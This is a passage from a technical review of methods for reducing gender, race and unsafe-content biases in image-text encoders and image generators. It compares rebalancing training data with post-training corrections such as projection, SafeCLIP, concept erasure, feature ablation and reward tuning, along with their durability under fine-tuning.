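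The labels come from an image classifier and a search for words in the caption. The team keeps the two sets of labels separate because merging them can hide a correlation. In an example with eight image-caption pairs, gender and occupation are uncorrelated if a label counts whenever it appears in either source, but the correlation is stronger than 0.5 within the images alone and within the captions alone. M4 therefore removes the correlation for all four combinations of image and caption labels.

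The tolerance can be too loose to remove an association when the group and the word are both rare. In the crime example, if the group makes up 2% of the corpus and its target is also 2%, the quantity in the second condition is about 0.00004. A tolerance of 0.0001 is larger than that, so rebalancing would leave the group's link with crime unchanged.

The study also tests a version that removes the correlations between gender and a set of extra words, called proxies. Pilots may remain associated with men even after M4 decorrelates the two, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery mostly appears with men elsewhere in the corpus. The 42 proxies came from a language model and include "briefcase", "computer", "gun" and "handcuff".

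### Changing the data partway through training

The team trained each CLIP model on one billion image-text pairs from the English part of Google's WebLI corpus. Some models used balanced data for the first 10% or 90% of training, then switched to the original data. Others started with the original data and used balanced data for the last 10% or 90%. The rest used one version throughout. The team also varied the size of the encoders and the length of their vectors, and ran each setup with three random seeds.

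To measure representation bias, the researchers gave each model 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and compared the average probabilities of "man" and "woman". Balancing the data reduced the gap, while training on more unbalanced data did not. The result depended heavily on the data used last, even if only for the final 10% of training. A developer can therefore correct this bias late by fine-tuning on balanced data, but a model that starts on balanced data can become biased again if the last stage uses the original data.

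By contrast, the effect of balanced data on association bias depended on how long the model trained on it, not on whether it came first or last. This bias was measured as the difference in each occupation's probability between pictures of men and women, in two datasets of faces and one of everyday scenes. Training on balanced data reduced the bias, but a short final stage on balanced data removed only a small part of it. Training longer on the original data made it stronger.

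The team did not test why the two biases differ. A general preference for "man" may be a single shift affecting all pictures, which a few updates can reverse, while links between gender and dozens of occupations may involve many visual features that the model has to relearn individually. The experiment also covers too few durations to show that association bias falls in strict proportion to time. The early 10% is somewhat unusual too, because the learning rate was still warming up for 5,000 of its roughly 6,100 training steps.

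The effect of timing can help an investigator decide where to search. If a model tends to match pictures of cars and furniture with men, the data from the end of training are the first place to look, even if they were a small part of the total. A link between a group and crime is an association bias, and data from any stage of training could have contributed to it. Fine-tuning on a small balanced set is unlikely to remove it.

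### Why proxies helped one bias and hurt the other

Proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with long vectors and long training. But association bias was worse with proxies than with balancing gender and occupation alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this is because the conditions conflict. M4 kept about 90% of the pairs, and when it cannot satisfy every condition at once, it may relax those for occupations to satisfy those for briefcases and computers.

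Balancing a proxy also carries a theoretical risk. It removes one indirect link from gender to occupation, but it can strengthen the remaining links if the list of proxies is incomplete, and nobody can list every object that connects men with flying, for example.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) built small tasks that show when balancing fails. They trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with colored noise at the top of each image that was correlated with the answer. Balancing digits and colors raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination from 38% to 84%. They then added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the answer, but balanced only the colors. The cross acted as an unbalanced proxy, and accuracy on the worst-performing group was 56%.

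Balancing produced 0% accuracy for the worst group when the color depended on both the digit and the other variable. Photographs can contain features like this. For instance, the cut of a police uniform may depend on both the job and the wearer's gender, so a model cannot learn to recognize the uniform without also learning about gender.

The same team balanced celebrity photographs for a classifier that detects blond hair. About half of the women in the dataset have blond hair, but only 7% of the men do. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. The balanced set had only 4,096 training images, which may explain part of the gap. Reweighting the groups did better in the D3M experiment on the same kind of task.

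### Effects on other abilities

M4 removed about 10% of the pairs in WebLI, and most of those pairs had pictures of people. An object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. On average, the balanced CLIP models became better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions.

The team traced both changes to the loss of pairs with people from the training data. Most pictures in ImageNet have no label for a person, while about 40% of those in COCO, a standard test of caption matching, have captions that mention people. When the researchers dropped random pairs with people instead of using M4, they saw the same changes. Replacing words such as "gentlemen" with neutral ones such as "people", without dropping pairs, had little effect on quality. The balanced models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so their lower bias did not come from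 losing that ability.

Better data and a newer architecture removed the drawback. The researchers discarded pairs whose text matched the image poorly, then trained two SigLIP encoders on ten billion pairs each, one of them using balanced data with proxies. To test for association bias, they had each model match an occupation to an image of either a man or a woman. The first three rows give the percentage-point gap between the genders for the most skewed occupation.

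| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without examples | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 points means about 65%. Balancing removed only 12% to 28% of the gap, depending on the test. The balanced model used proxies, which had worsened association bias in the earlier runs. A version without them might have done better, but the team did not train one.

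Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough on its own. They recommend using balanced data from the start and combining it with changes to the training method or the model's outputs. A side test on census records suggests that balancing can leave much of a bias in place. M4 reduced the gap between men and women in predictions of high income from 18.6 to 9.1 points, while methods that changed the training objective or adjusted the predictions reduced it to about one point. Those methods had higher error rates, at 16.4% to 19.9% compared with 15.6% for M4.

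Combining remedies can also backfire. In the digit task with the green cross, Schrouff and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged the network from using color. The accuracy of the lowest-scoring group fell to chance, probably because the network then relied entirely on the cross.

### Rebalancing in SigLIP 2

Tschannen and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since applied the 2024 study's balancing filters to the training data for SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, to address both the unequal numbers of men and women and the links between gender and occupation. The table shows representation bias, which is how many percentage points the model's choices are from an even split between genders.

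| Encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 (86 million parameters) | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| L/16 (303 million) | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| So400m/14 (400 million) | 33.9 | 7.5 |

The older L/16 encoder associated more than 85% of random pictures with "man" rather than "woman", while its SigLIP 2 successor associated only about 57% with one gender. SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and more varied languages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing. The multilingual data probably do not explain the drop, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP without the balancing filters scored 37.3, compared with 7.2 for a SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size. The new training objectives may have contributed.

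Tschannen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for B/16 to its size, but size made almost no difference in the original SigLIP. The small SigLIP 2 encoders were the only ones that went through an extra final stage of training, on four billion more examples. A larger model helped choose these examples by picking the most useful half or quarter of each batch of candidates. If that selection favored pictures of men, it could have undone some of the balancing, as we would expect from the timing experiment. Measuring the small encoders just before that stage would show whether it contributed to the weaker result.

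The SigLIP 2 report gives no figure for association bias, the kind of bias that balancing reduced least in 2024. The researchers found little change in the accuracy gap between income levels for recognizing household objects, which was 32.0 points for the older L/16 encoder and 31.1 for the new one.

When developers build on SigLIP 2, further training may undo its balance. If representation bias in an assistant also depends mostly on the data used last in training, the balance of the SigLIP 2 encoder in Qwen3-VL now depends mainly on Qwen's corpus. To trace a gender skew in the assistant, someone would have to test the encoder before and after Qwen's training.

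Adding more raw data does not replace balancing. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares SigLIP models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion unbalanced web examples. The larger dataset did not reduce representation bias or the association between gender and occupation, although it narrowed accuracy gaps between groups.

A comparison of 194 released models fits this pattern. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that models trained on larger and better datasets were fairly consistently more accurate for the worst-served group. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but only 0.05 with results on a test that combines several biases. That test uses pictures of cars, so it is indirect evidence about people. A model can also become more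 accurate for a poorly served group and still associate that group with crime.

### Race, age and combinations of groups

The early-and-late experiment measured only gender. A demonstration of M4 also balanced age, with targets of 12% of images for each gender and 1% for each age group, and removed the correlation between gender and age. But it did not test a model trained on the rebalanced data.

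Balancing representation would require discarding much more data for race than for gender. If 60% of the people in a corpus are White and 2% are Middle Eastern, making the two groups equal by deletion means discarding about 97% of the pictures of White people. Correcting only the association with crime would remove far less. In LAION-400M, the rate of crime-related captions is 3.9 times as high for pictures of Middle Eastern people as for pictures of White people. Dropping about three-quarters of the crime-captioned pictures of Middle Eastern people, a tiny part of the corpus, would equalize the rates. The result would depend on the labels, however, and labeling errors matter most for small groups.

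Balancing race and gender separately can also miss a stereotype about a combination of the two. Suppose 3% of pictures of Black men and 3% of pictures of White women have captions about crime, compared with 1% for Black women and 1% for White men. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 2% for each race and each gender, so both association biases are zero. M4 allows overlapping groups, so a developer could add "Black men" as a separate group, but each added group adds conditions that may compete with the others.

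*SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) provides some evidence that such combinations matter. It uses synthetic pictures that vary race, gender and physical characteristics, and measures how overrepresented the most favored group is in CLIP's top 60 search results. The score was 0.567 to 0.59 for pairs of traits and 0.693 for all three together. A score of 0.693 means the most favored group appeared twice as often as its share would predict. Part of the increase may be chance, because each three-way combination should appear only a few times among 60 results, and the score is based on the most overrepresented one.

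Synthetic pictures can also balance data without discarding scenes. Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024), in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, took 606,041 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions and made a male and a female version of each. An image model redrew only the visible skin, so clothes and background stayed the same, and a program changed gendered words such as "actress" in the captions. The team then trained CLIP models from scratch with none, half or all of the original pictures of people replaced by these pairs. It tested these models for ImageNet accuracy but not for bias, though they would have been a good test of how retraining affects bias. To measure bias, the team fine-tuned a CLIP model already trained on LAION-2B, which reduced the difference in how well the model recognized men and women.

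*They're All Doctors* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP on generated pictures that show the same scene with different people. It adds a second loss that pulls together the vectors of all versions of a scene, so that the vector for a picture of a doctor depends less on who the doctor is. The image generator has its own biases, but these were much weaker when the prompt contained "male CEO" or "female CEO" rather than just "CEO".

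Tests on race and age have also relied on fine-tuning. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) describes one that used FairFace portraits with a caption for each of 126 combinations of age, race and gender. The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model to treat races, or combinations of race and age, more evenly, then tested how well it predicted gender. This test can reveal unequal accuracy, but it does not measure whether the model links race or age with crime or other demeaning ideas. A more informative experiment for those links would be to train two encoders from scratch, one on a corpus in which race and crime captions are uncorrelated, and compare their labels for the same faces.

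## Correcting the trained model instead

Most people who find a harmful association cannot retrain the model on better data, but they can correct the trained model by changing its text vectors, its weights, its internal features or the pictures it produces.

### Removing a group direction from text vectors

The cheapest correction leaves the weights alone and edits the vectors that come out of the text encoder. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, start with phrases that name the groups, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The vectors of these phrases become the columns of a matrix *A*, which gives the projection matrix

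$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a text vector *z* by $P_0$ removes the part of *z* that lies along the group directions.

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis separates women (right) from men (left), and the vertical axis represents everything else about nursing. *A* is then the single column (1, 0), and $P_0$ sets the horizontal coordinate to zero, which turns the vector for "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8).

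| Picture | Vector | Similarity to "nurse" before | Similarity to "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Male nurse | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.96 |

A real encoder has hundreds of dimensions, and photographs of women and men also differ in hair, clothing and setting. Associations that depend on those features remain after the projection. Berg and colleagues decided against this kind of correction because Gonen and Goldberg had found in 2019 that the distances between "gender-neutralized" words still reflect gender bias.

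Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. They list pairs of phrases that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and look for a matrix that brings each pair together while staying close to $P_0$. The solution is

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,DD^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs, each column of *D* is the difference between the two vectors in one pair, and λ sets how strongly the matrix pulls the pairs together. This takes no training, images or labels.

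The benefit depended on the encoder. The team searched FairFace portraits with phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" and looked at the top 1,000 results. With CLIP's B/32 encoder, the more common gender's share fell from about 61% to 55%. With L/14 it stayed at 61%, but the most overrepresented race fell from about 2.2 to 1.6 times an even share.

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the team used only the calibration part of the formula, fitted it on 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. By human labels, the average gender imbalance fell from the equivalent of an 83–17 split to 76–24. The correction shrank the distance between the text vectors for the "male" and "female" versions of the unseen professions by about 70%, yet most of the skew remained, which suggests that the denoising network carries part of it.

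A correction that reduces bias in one kind of search may increase it in another. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) list results for Chuang and colleagues' method on CLIP's B/16 encoder in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. For searches with adjectives, the more common gender's share fell from about 63% to 58%. For occupations it rose from 70% to 73%, and for stereotyped phrases from 70% to 84%, increases that a test using only adjectives would have missed.

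### Fine-tuning the encoder on safe and unsafe pairs

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafeCLIP, the encoder that reduced unsafe output in *No Safe Dose*. The researchers built 165,000 sets of four items from MS COCO: an ordinary photograph, its caption, an unsafe rewrite of the caption by a language model, and a synthetic picture of what the rewrite describes. The rewrites cover 20 categories, including nudity, violence and hate.

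Fine-tuning moves each unsafe item to the place where the original CLIP put its safe counterpart, and holds the safe items still. For the text encoder, two of the terms in the loss are

$$L=-\cos\big(T(t^{*}),\,T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(T(t),\,T_0(t)\big)$$

*T* is the text encoder being trained, $T_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, *t* is a safe caption and $t^{*}$ is its unsafe rewrite. The loss is lowest when *T* maps both captions to the vector that $T_0$ gives the safe one. Corresponding terms train the image encoder, and further terms resembling CLIP's loss keep images aligned with captions. Because the vectors for safe inputs stay roughly the same, a generator built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. Replacing the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered unsafe output from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, a set of user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

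Poppi and colleagues also compared SafeCLIP with a CLIP model trained on DataComp's filtered data. They used unsafe text to retrieve pictures from a mix of ordinary and explicit ones. The original CLIP retrieved an explicit picture 57.1% of the time, the model trained on filtered data 55.6%, and SafeCLIP 8.4%.

This is weaker evidence about filtering than it seems. An accurate model will match explicit text with an explicit picture, and only SafeCLIP had learned not to. SafeCLIP had also trained on unsafe captions produced in the same way as the test captions. The DataComp model differs from the original CLIP in its whole training corpus, not just in filtering, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

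The correction also made the encoder worse at ordinary tasks. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on 11 image-classification tasks and, in a new set of 1,000 closely matched examples, how often an unsafe caption retrieved the picture paired with its safe counterpart.

| Version of CLIP L/14 | Classification accuracy | Unsafe captions that retrieved the safe picture |
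|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 4.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning on a small dataset alone accounts for about seven of the 22 points that SafeCLIP lost, since the version trained without unsafe pairs lost that much too. Yousaf and colleagues attribute much of the rest to badly matched pairs. For example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe one about a cake on a table next to fruit. SafeR-CLIP instead redirects each unsafe caption to the most similar safe one in the dataset, which in this example describes a child sitting at a table with food. It also stops pushing the unsafe item away from other safe captions that would fit. The team used one random seed, but the gains over SafeCLIP are large.

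This method is poorly suited to stereotypes. A portrait of a man and the word "criminal" are each harmless on their own, so neither has an unsafe version to redirect. The training pairs would have to differ in who is shown, as the generated scenes in *They're All Doctors* do.

### Erasing a concept from a generator

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image generator so that it no longer draws a chosen thing. In ESD, a widely used method, the developer fine-tunes the network so that its noise estimate for the unwanted concept matches the estimate for a replacement, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In simplified form, the loss is

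$$L=\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{erase}})-\epsilon_0(x_t,c_{\text{target}})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network being trained, and $\epsilon_0$ is a frozen copy. If the replacement is an empty prompt, a request for the erased concept produces what the generator would draw with no prompt. Another method, UCE, skips the fine-tuning and calculates new values for the weights that bring the text into the image network.

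Erasure suits things a generator should never draw. It works poorly for stereotypes, because a generator should still be able to draw both thieves and Middle Eastern people without linking them. Erasing one concept can also make generators worse at drawing others that were not targeted, as *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found.

Many erased concepts return after ordinary further training. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each corrected model on harmless images, such as pictures of other celebrities after 100 celebrities had been erased. The table shows how often four of the corrected models produced the erased content before and after that fine-tuning.

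| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

UCE barely changed, but it had not removed most unsafe images in the first place. On prompts chosen because they usually produce an unsafe picture, its rate was still 64.9% right after the erasure. Even so, its erasure can be undone. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tried to recover erased objects from models corrected with ESD and UCE, and reports that they reappeared in high quality after light fine-tuning. Erasure had apparently stopped the prompt from producing the concept without removing the model's ability to draw it.

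Suriyakumar and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that some of the erased concept must return whenever the new training overlaps with the directions that the erasure suppressed. Such overlap is hard to avoid in practice. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found in *SPQR* that safety corrections failed in several generators after benign fine-tuning, including newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. For most of the more robust correction methods, training a small add-on preserved safety better than updating all the weights.

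A test can make a correction look more complete than it is, even if the model isn't trained further. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a corrected generator can pass a benchmark that uses one fixed random seed and still produce unsafe images from other starting noise. Developers should therefore test each prompt with many seeds.

### Switching off internal features

An and colleagues' own method, DebiasLens, looks for the parts of an encoder that represent a group and turns them off. They first train a sparse autoencoder without group labels. It rewrites the encoder's output as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. They then use labeled faces or captions to find features that are active for at least 90% of one group but not for the others, and pick the strongest one for each group.

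When the model is in use, the program sets those features to zero, converts the list back into a vector $\hat v$ and mixes it with the original vector *v*:

$$v'=\alpha\,\hat v+(1-\alpha)\,v$$

The team mostly used α = 0.6. The table gives the approximate share of the more common gender among the top 1,000 FairFace portraits, so 50% is an even split.

| Encoder and correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
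|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, none | 62% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| B/16, image side | 58% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| B/16, text side | 54% | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| L/14, none | 61% | 69% | 63% | 67% |
| L/14, image side | 56% | 61% | 59% | 56% |
| L/14, text side | 59% | 66% | 65% | 62% |

DebiasLens did much better than projection on the stereotyped phrases. But correcting the text side worked best for one encoder and correcting the image side for the other, so a developer can't copy the settings from one model to the next.

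For gender, the gains from correcting the image encoder may have little to do with the chosen features. The B/16 image encoder had a skew score of 18.8 without any correction. At full strength (α = 1), switching off its gender features lowered the score to 10.5, and switching off random features lowered it to 10.6. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passing the vectors through the autoencoder, which may simply blur differences between faces. The age and race features did have an effect of their own. For race, switching them off lowered the skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random features.

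The blurring lowers the model's accuracy. When the team corrected the image side at α = 0.6, accuracy on ImageNette, an easy test with ten kinds of object, fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. At full strength, it fell to 59.1%.

The method also works on assistants that read images. LLaVA-1.5 answered significantly differently for men and women on 62% of the test prompts before the correction and on 50% after it (α = 0.6), with no loss on a general benchmark.

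### Rewarding safer images

Reward-based tuning has the generator draw pictures, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, get the score from an existing CLIP-style model, so they need no unsafe training images and no new safety classifier. They average that model's vectors for a few safe descriptions and for a few unsafe ones, and take the normalized difference as a safety direction *v*. If a prompt points toward the unsafe side, the reward for a picture with vector $z_I$ is

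$$r=z_I\cdot\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert}$$

where $z_T$ is the prompt's vector and α is 0.5. The best-scoring picture is one that fits a safer version of the request. The generator draws several pictures for each prompt, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If four pictures score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, the average is 0.24, so the update favors the last and discourages the first two. This keeps prompts with unusually high or variable rewards from dominating.

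The team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 72 GPU-hours. The training prompts included about 1,900 on nudity and 7,100 on everyday compositions. The results for I2P are:

| Version | Nude body parts detected | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | 48.9% |
| Tuned, main version | 31 | 18.1% |
| Tuned without safe descriptions | 15 | 33.4% |

The paper's abstract reports 15 detections and 18.07% together, but no single model achieved both. The version with the fewest nudity detections produced more inappropriate images than the original in the harassment category (39.6% compared with 37.5%). The main version improved in all seven categories, even though its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity.

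Tuning changed other abilities too. The main version did better on a benchmark for following complex prompts (47.8% against 42.1%), partly because its everyday training prompts resembled those in the benchmark. A version tuned only on nudity prompts scored 44.1%. Realism on ordinary captions got worse, with FID rising from 37.4 to 52.3, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on synthetic pictures.

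Tuning can also pass the scoring model's associations to the generator. If the scoring model's safety direction points toward pictures of one group, tuning would make the generator draw that group more often. The published tests measure unsafe content, not who appears in the pictures.

### Checking and editing the output

The last chance to intervene is after the picture has been generated. Output filters usually block anything that a classifier flags, which frustrates users when the classifier is wrong. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model that can both read and generate images to repair unsafe pictures. The model assesses the picture and either accepts it or generates a safer version, repeating this for several rounds. For the 27,253 training examples, GPT-4o wrote the assessments and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures.

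On prompts likely to produce unsafe images, the editor raised the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 85.3% to 94.4%. The match with the prompt hardly changed (a CLIP score of 32.6 against 33.6). PromptGuard, which changes the prompt instead, reached 96.9% but lowered the CLIP score to 25.1.

Zhang and colleagues report that the editor wrongly rejected 0.35% of safe pictures on I2P, compared with 37.7% for the strictest filter. The comparison favors the editor because it counts a picture as rejected only if the editor still hasn't accepted it after three rounds, so needlessly changing a safe picture doesn't count as an error. GPT-4o, which was used to train the editor, also supplied the safety labels for this test.

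Checking pictures one at a time cannot fix a skew between groups. If a generator shows men in 95 of 100 pictures of a chief executive, each picture is acceptable by itself. A checker would have to keep count across many requests or add variety at random.

An output checker works with any generator and needs no access to the weights. That makes it useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers. It gives little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave the checker out.

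### Direct comparisons with changing the data

Correcting a trained model doesn't require the training corpus, costs little and can target one association. It also did better in the few direct comparisons with changing the data. In *No Safe Dose*, the SafeCLIP encoder reduced unsafe output more than filtering did, and kept more of its advantage after fine-tuning on safe images. On census records, adjusting the training objective or the predictions nearly closed an income gap that rebalancing the data only halved. SafeCLIP also beat the DataComp model by a wide margin, though on a test that favored it.

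Two of these comparisons measured unsafe content and the census test used no images, so none of them involved a stereotype in an image-text model. To make the comparison for stereotypes, a developer would need to train one encoder on skewed data and another on a rebalanced version of that data, correct the first encoder, and then run the same bias tests on both before and after further training.

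### Filtered text models under further training

The best evidence that changes to training data can outlast corrections to a trained model comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on text without certain biology documents that could help someone misuse the science. They first flagged suspicious documents with a keyword search. In one version a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents, and in another the researchers removed them all, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

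The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on the targeted biology. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models corrected after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles soon undid the main after-training correction, but the filtered models still lacked the targeted knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

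O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this extends to every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up without any precise facts.

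A diffuse stereotype looks much more like a tendency than like narrow knowledge. The link between a group and crime may come from millions of accurate captions, with no small set of documents to remove. Further training could also restore the link without rare expert material, because almost any new scrape of the web would contain the same skew. The early-and-late experiment supports this, since a model's general preference for one gender followed whichever data came last. *No Safe Dose* found that, even for unsafe images, fine-tuning on safe pictures removed most of the benefit of filtering. The biology result is probably a better guide to narrow visual knowledge, such as what an obscure hate symbol looks like.

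| | Changing the data | Correcting the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Filtering can be cheap, but the developer has to train the model again | Low, from a single formula to about 72 GPU-hours in the examples above |
| Access needed | The corpus, labels for what it contains and the means to train the model | The weights or text vectors; only the pictures for an output checker |
| Durability | Strong for narrow knowledge in text models; later training can restore unsafe output and group skews | Harmless fine-tuning often undoes it; users of open models can leave out separate safeguards |
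| Side effects | Filters can remove women, minority groups and whole topics; rebalancing can reduce the number of people in the data | Lower accuracy, damage to other concepts and sometimes more bias on a different test |
| Best suited to | Skews spread over many harmless pairs, and material a model should never learn | One known association, or a category of unsafe pictures |

Developers can also combine data filtering with corrections to the trained model. O'Brien and colleagues got their most resistant models by correcting filtered models after training. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and the correction addressed this. Filtering and the safer encoder also worked well together in *No Safe Dose*. But combinations can backfire, as in Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiment, so each added remedy needs its own bias tests.
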